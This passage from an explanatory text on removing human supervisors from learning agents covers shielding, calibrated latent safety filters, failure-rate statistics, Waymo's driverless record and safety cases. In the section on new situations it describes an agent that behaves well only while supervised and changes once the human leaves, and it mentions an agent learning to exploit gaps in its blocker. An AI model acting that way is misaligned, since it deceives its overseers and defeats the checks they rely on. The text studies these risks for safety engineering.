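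Nobody has to define $E$ or even think of it, which is a great advantage over a blocker that learns from examples of danger. Cohen and Hutter also note that a human watching an agent may not recognise a complicated sequence of actions that ends in disaster, but would be very unlikely to carry it out.

However, the necessary level of pessimism can be extreme. If $w_E$ is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.99999999. At $\beta = 0.95$, the formula limits the risk only to a value far above 1, which guarantees nothing. Having the mentor choose every action for an initial period can help by strengthening the agent's belief in the true environment.

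The pessimistic agent treats any event that has never happened as a possible disaster, even if the event would be good, so the mentor may have to demonstrate many useful things first. The agent can still improve on the mentor within these limits. If the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between actions worth 1 and 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better one more often.

The theorem assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models and that the rewards the agent receives stay above some positive minimum. It covers only events that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory. Nobody can run the agent except with very simple models, because the calculations are otherwise intractable.

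*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* proves a stronger result about performance for a similar agent. The agent's regret relative to its best mentor is sublinear, and its own policy does not trigger any given simple event until a mentor has done so. Finding a version that a computer could run and stopping the agent from creating an unsafe successor remain future work.

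## What can be proved when safety rests on a learned model

A proof of safety can also rest on a learned model if the model's prediction error has a known bound. For small systems such as a pendulum, these proofs cover everything the agent does. Newer methods work from camera images, some on real robot arms, but their theorems cover much less. These theorems bound, for example, how often a filter lets a danger through or how often a prediction is further off than expected. They also assume that the agent keeps meeting situations like those in the data used to set the bound.

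### How prediction error limits the look-ahead

Most of these guarantees have the same form. If the model's prediction of the next state is never off by more than $\varepsilon$ within some region, and the agent takes an action only when every state within $\varepsilon$ of the prediction is safe, then the agent cannot cause a catastrophe while it stays in that region.

Over several steps, the errors build up. If the environment magnifies a difference between two states by a factor of at most $L$ per step, the total error $E$ satisfies $E_{k+1} \le L E_k + \varepsilon$. After $H$ steps,

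$$E_H \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1.1$, the bound is:

| Look-ahead length | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.06 |
| 13 | 0.25 |
| 26 | 1.09 |

Suppose these numbers apply to the position of the slow-braking puck, which needs 13 steps and a distance of 0.144 to stop from top speed. The puck is certain to stay out of the zone only if its predicted stopping point is at least 0.25 short of it, so it has to start braking 0.39 away, nearly three times its stopping distance. A five-step prediction is accurate to 0.06, but the puck is still moving when the prediction ends. A look-ahead long enough to avert a non-local catastrophe may therefore be too long to trust. MBHI's ten-step check had no such bound.

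One remedy is to correct the agent's course after every observation, so that differences shrink instead of growing. If each step multiplies the existing error by 0.9 instead of 1.1, the total error never exceeds 0.1, however long the plan is. Another remedy is to avoid long predictions by proving that each safe step leads to a state where another safe step is available.

### Shielding

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues work out the allowed actions before the agent starts to learn. An engineer first writes the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "the tank never holds less than a litre". The engineer also supplies an abstraction, a simplified model with finitely many states that allows for everything the real environment might do.

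Software then treats the problem as a game between the agent and the environment. It marks as lost every state that breaks a rule, then every state from which the environment can force the agent into a lost state, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. The shield permits only actions that cannot lead to a lost state.

Suppose an abstract puck moves in whole cells, and braking reduces its speed by 1 before each move. If it brakes from speed 3, it slides two cells, then one, and stops. At speed 3, it is therefore lost if the zone is three cells away or less. The shield lets it coast from seven cells away, because it will still have four cells left, but makes it brake from six. The calculation needs no look-ahead length. It uses the same backward reasoning as Nakamura and colleagues' latent filter, but can give an exact answer because the list of states is finite.

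The agent then keeps the rules during and after training, whatever learning algorithm it uses, and nobody has to watch. This guarantee is strong, but it depends on the abstraction. If the brakes might fail once on a wet floor, the puck needs three more cells to stop at speed 3, and the engineer has to include that possibility. If the engineer leaves it out, the proof is still valid but covers only a dry floor. Shielding also works only for dangers that somebody can write down.

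### Expanding a region that is known to be safe

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, start with a small safe region and enlarge it as a learned model improves. The model is a Gaussian process, which gives each prediction a margin of error. As the agent gathers data inside the safe region, the margins for nearby predictions shrink, and the software can certify more states as safe.

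To certify a state, the software uses a Lyapunov function $v$, which gives every state a height, with the goal at zero. If the policy moves the agent downhill from every state below some level, an agent that starts below that level can never climb above it. A prediction of one step is enough to check this. Since the prediction is uncertain, the highest plausible next height $u_n(x)$ has to be lower than the present one:

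$$u_n(x) < v(x) - L_{\Delta v}\,\tau.$$

The last term is a safety margin for the states between the grid points, because the software can only check points spaced $\tau$ apart.

For example, suppose a state has height 0.50 and the grid allowance is 0.03, so the next height must be below 0.47 for the state to be certified. If the predicted next height is 0.40 with a margin of error of 0.09, the next height could be 0.49, and the state stays uncertified. If more data cuts the margin to 0.06, the highest plausible value is 0.46 and the state joins the safe region.

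With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, every region certified during learning is truly safe. The proof assumes that:

- nearby states and actions have similar results, with a known limit on the difference;
- the model's margins of error hold for every state and action at once;
- somebody supplies a suitable Lyapunov function;
- the agent starts with a policy that is safe near the goal.

In simulation, a neural network learned to balance a pendulum this way without ever letting it fall. "Safe" here means that the agent can always return to its goal. This definition suits a pendulum better than a robot that must not spill a drink.

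The second assumption is the most demanding because it includes states the agent has never visited. The data support conclusions about those states only if the dynamics are smooth, which they are not at the sharp edge of a slippery patch.

The size of the grid is also a problem, because it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 points per dimension, a pendulum described by two numbers needs 10,000 grid points, and the six-number puck world needs a trillion. Nakamura and colleagues used a latent state of 544 numbers in one experiment, and even two points per dimension would give more than $10^{163}$ grid points.

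Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, look several steps ahead, with provable margins around the whole predicted path. Every plan must end in a region already known to be safe, so if the agent finds no new safe plan at the next step, it can finish the old one. The look-ahead only has to reach the safe region, however long the task is. They tested the method on a pendulum and on a pole balanced on a cart, which are again small systems.

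### Setting a filter's threshold from known dangers

For filters that work from camera images, researchers have mostly used conformal calibration, which needs neither a grid nor an accurate classifier. It relies on labelled examples held out from training.

Mootz and colleagues used this method to compare latent filters, aiming for each filter to let through at most 2% of hazardous actions. They scored 598 hazardous actions with the danger classifier and set the threshold at the 11th lowest score. The filter refuses any action that scores at or above the threshold. If a new hazard comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the order, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 11 in 599, or 1.8%. The bound still holds with a poor classifier, but the filter usually refuses more safe actions.

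Limiting the miss rate to $\delta$ requires at least $1/\delta - 1$ examples of danger, which is 49 for a limit of 2% and 9,999 for a limit of one in 10,000. If dangers came up as often as they do for the beginner in Pong, a person would have to watch for about 1.8 hours to collect 49 examples and 369 hours to collect 9,999.

The bound is an average over all kinds of hazard, and this can hide a serious weakness. In the simulated maze that Mootz and colleagues used, a ball could hit a wall or a block that stood in a different place each time. They calibrated three filters to the same 2%:

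| Source of the filter's latent state | All hazards let through | Block hazards let through | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters met the target, allowing for sampling error. But the first let through more than 15% of block hazards because its latent state contained almost no information about the block. This was tested with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The first filter treated both scenes alike in every pair. Calibrating separately on block hazards would correct the rate, but this works only for a type of hazard that somebody has already identified.

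The limit also applies to each hazard separately. If a filter misses 2% of attempts, an agent that makes 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, calibrated a filter on a real Franka robot arm. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and the filter had to prevent spills. They set the target miss rate at 12% and let the robot spill rice 50 times to get calibration data.

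With a full bottle, the arm spilled rice in 14% of 50 trials, close to the target, whether the filter used only a camera or also had a touch sensor. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the filter with the touch sensor allowed pouring in 60% of trials and the camera-only filter in 18%. Calibration made up for the camera-only filter's missing information by making it stop most pours.

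### Bounding the error instead of the danger

Seo and colleagues' filter treats a situation as unsafe when disagreement within its ensemble exceeds a threshold. They calibrated the threshold on familiar situations because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar ones. Their theorem therefore bounds how often the filter flags a familiar situation as unfamiliar, but not how often it fails to flag an unfamiliar danger, which matters more for safety.

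The evidence on that error comes from tests. In 1,000 simulated trials, a Franka arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The arm failed dangerously in 41% of trials without a filter, 30% with the filter of Nakamura and colleagues, and 20% with the new filter. The researchers also replayed 50 failed Jenga moves on a real arm, and the tower fell less often with the new filter than with the older one.

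The method of Cao and Bansal allows for every latent state within an adjustable radius of the predicted one. Their theorem limits the share of steps on which the true error exceeds the radius. With their settings for the real robot arm and a run of $T$ steps, the limit is

$$0.2 + 0.25 + \frac{17}{T},$$

and it holds with a probability of at least 75%. In a run of 100 steps, about seven seconds, the error could exceed the radius on 62% of steps without contradicting the theorem. An error outside the radius need not cause an accident, but a bound this loose says little about safety. The case for the method rests on its robot trials, and Cao and Bansal state that it offers no formal safety guarantee.

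*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a guarantee for a whole plan. It calibrates a bound on the one-step error that holds at all $T$ steps of the plan with probability $1-\delta$, by allowing a failure probability of only $\delta/T$ at each step. For a 20-step plan with a total failure probability of 5%, each step is allowed 0.25%, which takes at least 399 held-out transitions to calibrate.

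The planner carries these errors forward to compute a *tube*, the range of latent states the robot might be in at each step. It also plans how to correct deviations, so the tube widens more slowly than the errors in the table of growing errors. The whole tube must stay within the region that a calibrated classifier predicts is safe. By the theorem, the latent state stays inside the tube with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the errors during the run resemble those in the calibration data and the planner has allowed for them correctly.

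In simulation, two robot arms using the planner with tubes moved a rope past an obstacle in 35 trials without ever touching it. The same planner without tubes was safe in only 69% to 78% of trials. When an arm had to carry a cube below a height limit, it obeyed the limit in 94% of trials with tubes and at most 31% without. These improvements are large, but 35 trials without an accident are still compatible with a true accident rate of 8%. Real arms also moved a rope, but only with the basic planner, so the safety method has not been tested on a physical robot.

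The planner also makes the main assumption less likely to hold. Nath and colleagues calibrated on varied, randomised runs, but a planner searches for actions with good predicted results. Model exploitation could therefore make the model's errors larger than they were in the calibration data.

### A perfect model can still miss the danger

Even a model with no prediction error does not guarantee safety if its latent state leaves out something that safety depends on. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove this and give an example with a simulated pole on a cart. The cart must not run off its track, but the latent state records only the pole's angle and how fast it is turning. Without friction, the pole moves the same way wherever the cart is, so the model can predict its latent state perfectly. In two runs with identical latent histories, the cart left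 opposite ends of the track, after 9.0 seconds in one and 1.8 seconds in the other. No monitor that receives only the latent state and the actions could have told the two runs apart.

Their positive result therefore needs two safety margins, one for the model's prediction error and one for how much the true danger can vary between physical states that share the same latent state. If the part of the physical state missing from the latent state settles by itself, the second margin is finite and a guarantee is possible. In their linear analysis, no margin is large enough if the missing part can drift without limit and safety depends on it.

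They also trained 30 pairs of encoders on the cart and pole. In each pair, one encoder had the extra task of making the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. The estimated margins left some usable safe region for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra task, and for none of the others. Prediction error did not reflect this difference, and was on average slightly higher for the encoders with the extra task. A low prediction error is therefore weak evidence that a world model is fit for a safety filter. An engineer can use the margins to help choose an encoder but not to certify one, because they were estimated from samples.

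Kim and colleagues found a similar problem on their real arm, which held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A filter with an ordinary camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, because the colour images revealed little about temperature. With an infrared camera as well, it lifted the pan every time. A third filter used only the ordinary camera, but its world model had learned to predict infrared images during training. It also lifted the pan every time, though at more variable temperatures because it still could not measure temperature directly. An extra sensor may therefore be needed only during training, provided the engineers know which quantity is missing.

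### When the definition of danger is also learned

In shielding, an engineer defines danger exactly. A latent filter usually learns it from labelled examples, and a conformal bound covers only the dangers that those labels include. Suppose the human overlooks 5% of real dangers and the filter, having learned from those labels, lets all of them through. If it also misses 2% of the rest, its true miss rate is

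$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 6.9\%.$$

More calibration data from the same person would not reveal the difference.

The bounds also assume *exchangeability*, which means that the new case and the calibration cases were equally likely to come in any order. A new situation, such as Cao and Bansal's slippery patch, breaks this assumption. The filter can also break it, because it takes the robot into recovery movements that may be missing from the calibration data. Mootz and colleagues proved their 2% bound for the random actions in their recordings and have not yet extended it to the actions a planner proposes.

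Engineers could recalibrate on the trained agent's own behaviour. But in the later stages of Pong, the agent makes only one dangerous attempt per 100,000 observations, so at that rate a person would have to watch for about 1,090 hours to collect the 49 hazards needed for a 2% bound.

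## Deciding whether the human can leave

Few real machines meet the assumptions behind the theorems in the last two sections, so a team that wants to remove the supervisor usually has to rely on test results. Some people argue that test results can never be enough. The driverless taxi company Waymo is the best case for checking that argument, because it removed its safety drivers after years of testing and its record since then is public.

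### The argument for requiring a guarantee

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some errors are irreparable.
2. An agent in the real world will meet situations that never came up in training or testing.
3. Tests reveal the agent's behaviour only in the situations they sample.
4. Therefore, testing cannot justify leaving the agent alone, and only a guarantee can.

Plaut prefers "irreparable" to "irreversible" because people can make up for some errors that they can't undo. The owner of a broken plate, for example, can buy another. If a robot can't break anything worse than plates, the argument doesn't apply, and the owner only has to compare the cost of plates with the cost of supervision. The argument does apply to a robot that could kill somebody, but it doesn't show that the risk has to be zero. Human drivers kill people every year, and society still lets them drive because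 the risk per mile is low. Irreparable harm is a reason to demand a very low failure rate, and a guarantee is one possible way to show that the rate is low enough.

Plaut argues that new situations are inevitable, since no training can cover everything and the world keeps changing afterwards. The training data may also not determine the right behaviour. In Plaut's example, a robot learns to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and later finds a vase there. Its training data doesn't establish whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. Plaut also cites an accident in which a self-driving car hit a pedestrian, partly because it could not identify people crossing outside a crosswalk. The car had a safety driver, who did not stop it in time, so keeping the human does not guarantee safety either.

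Removing the human can create a new situation for the agent. An agent that only pretends to behave well under supervision would pass every supervised test and then change its behaviour once the human leaves. This is not a concern with a simple controller whose inputs are the same whether or not anyone is watching, but with a very capable agent, more supervised tests would not rule it out.

How often new situations come up depends on where the agent works. In the four-by-four gridworld, a person can check every possible decision. Engineers can keep an agent out of conditions it has not mastered. In October 2026, Tesla's robotaxis in Austin stopped running at 11 p.m. because the company was still working on avoiding pets in the dark, according to Elon Musk in the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026).

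Engineers can also use test records to estimate how often a new type of case will occur. By the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical formula, the chance that the next case is of an unseen type is roughly the share of recorded cases whose type has occurred exactly once. If engineers sort 10,000 near misses by type and 50 of them are the only one of their type, the chance that the next near miss is of a new type is about 0.5%. The estimate doesn't predict what the agent will do when that happens.

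### What clean tests can establish

It is true that tests cover only sampled situations, but a random sample also supports conclusions about cases outside it. Suppose an agent fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

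The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. The approximation is good from about 30 trials upwards.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million |

WHIRL's robot hand picked up a cube in all 30 trials, but its true failure rate could still be about 10%, because $n$ trials without a failure give an upper bound of about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. At 22.5 seconds each, the length of a full attempt at WHIRL's drawer task, these would take one robot more than two years, running day and night. A single failure would raise the bound to about $4.7/n$, and the team would then need about 4.7 million trials to show the same thing.

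Even a failure rate of one in a million tasks may be too high. A robot that performs 1,000 tasks a day would fail about once every three years, but a fleet of 1,000 such robots would average about one failure a day.

The bound holds only if deployment resembles the tests. Suppose a robot spends 1% of its working time on wet floors and always falls there. A random sample of 300 trials has a 95% chance of including a wet floor and exposing the problem, but no number of trials on dry floors would expose it. The agent also has to stay the same. Strictly speaking, retraining produces a new agent, so the count of clean trials restarts at zero.

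Counting clean trials is also inefficient when danger is rare, because most trials contain nothing dangerous. A team with a blocker can measure two rates separately and multiply them:

$$\text{catastrophe rate} = \text{rate of dangerous attempts} \times \text{false negative rate}.$$

If the agent makes one dangerous attempt per 100,000 steps, and the blocker stops all 300 staged dangers, the catastrophe rate is at most about one in ten million steps. Showing this directly would take 30 million steps without a catastrophe. The estimate from staged dangers holds only if they are like the real ones and the agent does not learn to exploit gaps in the blocker, as it did in Road Runner.

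Testing can justify letting an agent run unsupervised if the tolerable failure rate is high enough to measure and the tests resemble deployment. A guarantee is not always necessary, but requiring one is reasonable when a single failure would be intolerable and nobody can run enough realistic trials.

### Whether a proof avoids the problem

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues made the best-known case for guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. Shielding has the same structure on a small scale, with an engineer's abstraction as the world model and rules in temporal logic as the specification.

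Such a proof covers every situation in the model, including those nobody has tested, so it meets the requirement argued for above. Critics doubt that the model can be good enough. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs can at best cover rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour in the physical world, over short periods. Writing the specification is also difficult, since nobody has a formula for "do no harm".

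Supporters can fairly answer that a world model doesn't have to be exact if it is as cautious as a shield's abstraction, and that a specification can be narrow. For example, a rule about the level in a tank doesn't cover most ethical concerns, but it may cover the one accident that matters in a particular factory.

Somebody still has to observe the real environment to find out whether it stays within the model. Suppose engineers prove that the slow-braking puck never enters the forbidden zone as long as its brakes work. They no longer have to test for collisions from every position and speed, but they do have to test the brakes. The $3/n$ rule now applies to the assumption instead of the outcome, so after 3,000 clean tests the brakes could still fail 0.1% of the time. The proof helps if the assumption is easier to test than the outcome, as it is with brakes, but it helps very little if the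 assumption is that a neural network's prediction errors stay small everywhere, including places the robot has never been.

### Staying on call, or releasing in stages

Plaut argues that constant supervision becomes impractical as the number of agents grows, but that agents should be deployed in high-stakes work only if people can at least partially supervise them. One person could look after many agents if each one asked for help when unsure. Plaut accepts that this may stop working when there are too many agents per person, and that commercial pressure may lead companies to deploy agents anyway. The larger difficulty is that the agent has to detect when it needs help, and the detectors in the CoinRun experiments did this poorly.

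Others hold that strong statistical evidence and a gradual release are enough. A company starts with a few machines in easy conditions, collects clean miles or hours, and expands. The $3/n$ rule gives the risk it accepts by doing so. After $n$ clean miles, the failure rate could be as high as $3/n$ per mile, so the expected number of failures in the next $m$ miles could be as high as

$$\frac{3m}{n}.$$

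If the company doubles its total mileage in one stage, it could have up to three failures. Splitting the same miles into many tiny stages lowers the total only to about two. Small stages help mainly because the company can stop after the first failure. Stopping is useful if the failure is a car crash, since it may prevent hundreds more, but it doesn't help if the failure must never happen even once.

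### How Waymo removed the safety driver

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and made its first fully driverless trip on public roads in 2015. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that its cars had driven over 20 million miles on public roads by late 2020, most of them with a trained operator who could take over. By 2020, Waymo was expanding driverless rides around Phoenix.

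A safety driver makes testing safer but the results harder to interpret, because crashes the driver prevents never enter the record. A simple count of takeovers is a poor substitute for a count of those crashes. *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently* (Evans) reports that Google's cars went 1,244 miles per intervention in 2015 and 5,128 in 2016, while Nissan's figure rose from 14 to 246. Google's 2016 figure is about 195 interventions per million miles. Human drivers have about 0.21 crashes per million miles that seriously injure or kill someone, so hardly any of those takeovers can have prevented a crash that serious, and the count doesn't show which ones did.

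Waymo's answer is to simulate what would have happened otherwise. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how the company combines these simulated collisions with real ones to predict a crash rate for each new version of its software, and then compares the prediction with human drivers. This is one of twelve criteria for release. Others include:

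- staged conflicts in which another road user makes a mistake, where Waymo compares the software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road;
- coverage of scenarios with a high potential for injury, including how often engineers still discover new ones;
- behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists;
- how often a car stops or gets stranded where it endangers or delays others.

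Favarò and colleagues work for Waymo, and their paper leaves out the numerical targets, so readers can't tell how strict the criteria are. They state that nobody can yet add up all the risks of such a complex system into one number. A committee of senior managers makes a recommendation about the release, and a safety board decides. The board also sets the roads and weather conditions the new version may drive in, the maximum mileage, how that mileage is divided between cities, and how quickly the release spreads through the fleet. The company can suspend the service, and single events have blocked or restricted releases.

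Regulators also moved in stages. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), California's Public Utilities Commission admitted Waymo to its pilot with safety drivers in July 2019, granted two intermediate approvals in 2022, and approved driverless deployment in August 2023. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has since tightened its own rules. Under the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for commercial deployment. Automotive Fleet reports a minimum of 50,000 miles in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

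A car that completed 50,000 miles without a serious-injury crash could still have a true rate of 60 such crashes per million miles, almost 300 times the human rate. Driving that far can reveal that a system is unsafe, but showing that it is safe requires other evidence.

### The human help that remains

Driverless car services still involve people. Waymo's release process covers remote and roadside assistance, and California's new rules set standards for remote staff. This arrangement is close to the partial supervision that Plaut recommends.

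Remote staff can't respond quickly enough to prevent most crashes. A car at 30 miles an hour covers about 40 metres in the three seconds a person might need to respond. Waymo therefore designs its cars to reach a "minimal risk condition" without help, for example by pulling over somewhere safe, when they meet conditions outside their limits. Driverless operation is not allowed when snow or ice is widespread on the road.

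Stopping can itself be dangerous, for example when a car calls for help and stops in a fast lane, so there is a release criterion for it.

### The record without a driver

By the end of June 2026, Waymo cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. These are the rates per million miles:

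| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't explain the difference, even with so few crashes, because the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate.

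The evidence is much weaker for a single city. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, which the company lists as a 100% reduction. By the $3/n$ rule, the true rate could still be as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta cars are probably safer than human drivers, given the results elsewhere, but the Atlanta data alone are not enough to show this.

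An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the overall conclusion. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The reduction is smaller than in Waymo's own figures, but the institute counted a broader range of crashes (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, 2026).

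Raw crash counts can give the opposite impression. Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, mostly because there were more cars on the road. More than 80% of the crashes reported there in 2026 caused no apparent injury. The Los Angeles Times lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, and Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. Experts told the paper that the data still come from limited operating conditions. For example, Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so the comparison doesn't apply to freeway driving.

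Waymo's record is strong evidence against the view that an agent needs a proved guarantee before the human can leave. It is weaker evidence that Waymo knew enough when it removed the human, because Waymo drove nearly all of these miles afterwards. A company with worse methods might also have been lucky for its first few million miles.

Cars are also an unusually favourable case. People already tolerate the crash rate of human drivers, which provides an accepted benchmark. One crash harms a limited number of people, and the company can learn from it and scale back its operations. A car can usually stop. An agent that controls a chemical plant may have none of these advantages, and 271 million miles on city streets are weak evidence about its safety. Waymo's record also does not show whether Plaut's position or purely statistical release is better, because Waymo has used both.

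### Safety cases

If mileage is not enough and a company cannot produce a full proof, it can combine its evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In its safety case, Waymo describes the system, its development methods and its test results, and explains why it considers the release criteria sufficient. California now requires a safety case for a permit. It must cover at least 14 safety areas, according to the law firm Covington (2026), and the DMV evaluates its substance and may bring in outside experts.

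OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases for its most capable models and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release. The company had earlier described safety cases as a goal. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it accepted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because models show new and complex behaviour at each level of capability.

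A reader can accept every test result in a safety case and still disagree that together they are enough, whereas anyone who accepts a theorem's assumptions has to accept its conclusion. New evidence can also overturn a safety case, but a correct proof stays correct even if its assumptions turn out to be false in practice. However, a safety case can cover questions that a theorem leaves open, such as whether the assumptions hold, who checks the brakes, and what happens when a sensor fails. A theorem can be part of a safety case, but the rest of the case then has to show that the theorem applies.

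Safety cases can be biased because the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. Waymo has a separate team write its safety case to reduce this bias, but that team still works for Waymo. A regulator that examines the substance of the safety case, as California's now does, is a better check.

### A decision procedure

The following procedure orders these considerations to avoid unnecessary testing. At each step, a team should base its decision on the worst realistic failure, not the average one.

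1. **Severity.** Decide how bad the worst failure would be and how often it would be tolerable across the whole fleet. If no rate above zero is tolerable, tests alone cannot justify removing the human.
2. **Reversibility.** Find out whether people can repair the damage, and at what cost. If they always can, a staged release with ordinary statistics is enough, and the remaining steps only help to save money.
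3. **Time to respond.** Measure how long the agent's warnings come before the last moment at which anyone could prevent the failure. If a person needs longer than that, a human on call doesn't protect against this failure, and the agent has to handle it without help.
4. **Safe fallback.** Identify something the agent can do until help arrives, and test it in the conditions that would trigger the call. If no fallback exists, as with a puck that is already moving too fast to stop, the agent must keep a larger distance from danger or the human must stay.
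5. **False negative rate.** Stage realistic dangers, count how many get past the blocker, and use the 95% upper bound, not the observed rate. Multiply it by the number of dangerous attempts expected in deployment, and compare the result with the tolerable rate from step 1.
6. **Conditions for the human's return.** Write down, before the human leaves, which events will bring supervision back.

Suppose a delivery cart makes ten decisions a second for 2,000 hours a year, or 72 million decisions. If one decision in 100,000 is dangerous, its blocker has to stop 720 a year. Even if the blocker stopped all 300 dangerous decisions staged to test it, its false negative rate could still be 1%, which would mean about seven accidents a year.

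If an accident means a dropped plastic cup, the human can leave. If it means a serious injury, and the owner will accept one in 100 years, the blocker may miss only one danger in 72,000. Demonstrating that would take about 216,000 staged dangers without a miss. The owner is better off using a cart too slow and light to seriously injure anyone, because engineers can check its speed and weight far more easily than they can check the blocker. Alternatively, engineers could prove that the cart always stops in time if its brakes and sensors work, and then test the brakes and sensors. If neither is possible, the human should stay.

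The human should come back after any serious accident, any change to the software or the task, or any move to a new kind of place. The human should also come back if there are signs of trouble before an accident. For example, the cart's blocker is expected to stop about 60 actions a month. If it stops 90 one month, that is about four standard deviations above the expected number, assuming the attempts are independent, so the cart or its surroundings have probably changed. A sharp fall deserves attention too, because the blocker may have stopped recognising the danger. Its log contains only the dangers it caught, so the team has to keep testing the blocker with staged dangers after the human has left.
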